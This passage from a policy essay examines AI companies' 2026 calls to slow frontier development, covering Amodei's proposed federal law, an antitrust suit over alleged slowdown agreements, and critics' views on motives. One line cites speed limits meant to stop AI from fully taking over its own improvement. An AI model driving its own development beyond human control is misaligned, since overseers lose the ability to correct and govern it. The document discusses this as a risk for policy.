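In November, Amodei asked for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and slower development in general. We would expect this from a company that wants to bind its rivals, but also from one that wants to raise their costs by requiring things it already does, such as hosting evaluators. The speed limit is the most telling of the five because it would also restrict Anthropic's own research.

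### The antitrust suit and the exemption

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, AI users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, alleging that they had agreed to slow down. The racing game shows why such agreements raise antitrust concerns. The agreement that makes the public safer in that game also doubles both companies' profits, so a cartel would want the same agreement and could call it a safety measure.

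Appealing to safety might not help the companies much in court. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous designs. The Court replied that a defendant can't justify restraining competition by arguing that competition is harmful. Users who successfully sued over an illegal slowdown could also collect three times their losses.

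Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wanted a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a new law or an exemption before working on safety.

They can both be right, because they have different activities in mind. Two companies can each hire evaluators without agreeing on anything, and telling a rival how an attack happened is unlikely to break the law. But promising a rival to delay a model's release by six months looks a lot like promising to sell less, the kind of agreement antitrust law treats most harshly.

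In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) reject the request for an exemption as "a ruse" and prefer to set rules for how companies hold safety talks until Washington shows more leadership. Their suspicion is reasonable, because once rivals are allowed to discuss how fast to improve their models, outsiders can't easily tell whether they are also discussing prices or how to keep out a start-up. A government official could attend the talks and publish what the companies agree to, but someone would still have to decide whether a delay was necessary for safety.

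Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement. But a favourable answer doesn't prevent customers from suing, so the four companies would still face this kind of lawsuit.

A law that limited the pace of AI development would make most of the dispute unnecessary. Companies can obey the same law without agreeing on anything, and they are allowed to ask Congress for it together. Anthropic and its rivals should therefore prefer a law to an exemption, unless they care more about setting the pace themselves than about being safe from each other. Amodei's September essay left both possibilities open, while his November outline moved towards a law.

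### Did the companies want to forestall harsher law?

The timing of the calls partly fits this explanation. Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon resigned, during what Berkowitz describes as "a sudden surge of public and congressional outrage". Within weeks, Sanders's proposed ban was before Congress and NGOs had called for a moratorium. A plan for slower progress could look moderate next to either. But Anthropic had already suggested slowing or suspending development in June, and Altman had said in late July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily. Coxon's resignation can't explain those statements, though a general fear of regulation might.

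Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they hindered it. He argues that Amodei has consistently wanted the government to make everyone do the testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf would rather give companies less influence over the rules. He cites Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and thinks the agency could do much more to hold the industry liable under its existing powers.

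The explanation doesn't fit Anthropic's position on state laws and lawsuits well. A company that wants to forestall harsher law should ask for a weak federal law that replaces stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei rejects both in his November essay. He wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new law. This would raise Anthropic's score on who pays for harm from 0 to 2, though only by keeping a right that victims already have.

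OpenAI fits the explanation better, because its June blueprint asked Congress to override state laws on frontier safety. It also had more to fear from the states, several of which sued it in 2026. But a company that only wanted one set of rules could make the same request, so OpenAI's motive remains uncertain.

The weak draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress reflects less well on the company than Amodei's rejection of these protections does. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei's November essay backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills by name. All three concern China's access to advanced chips or the machines that make them, so they would mostly burden chip companies and Chinese developers. Support for the MONITOR Act would be more convincing, because that bill would require Anthropic to get government approval for its own releases.

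Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability but thinks that even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate". In his view, Anthropic encourages its rivals both to copy its safety measures and to race towards superintelligence. Amodei accepts that there is a tension, because a leading company has more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". That puts him closer to the White House than to the NGOs that called for a moratorium, even though he warns of many of the same dangers as those NGOs.
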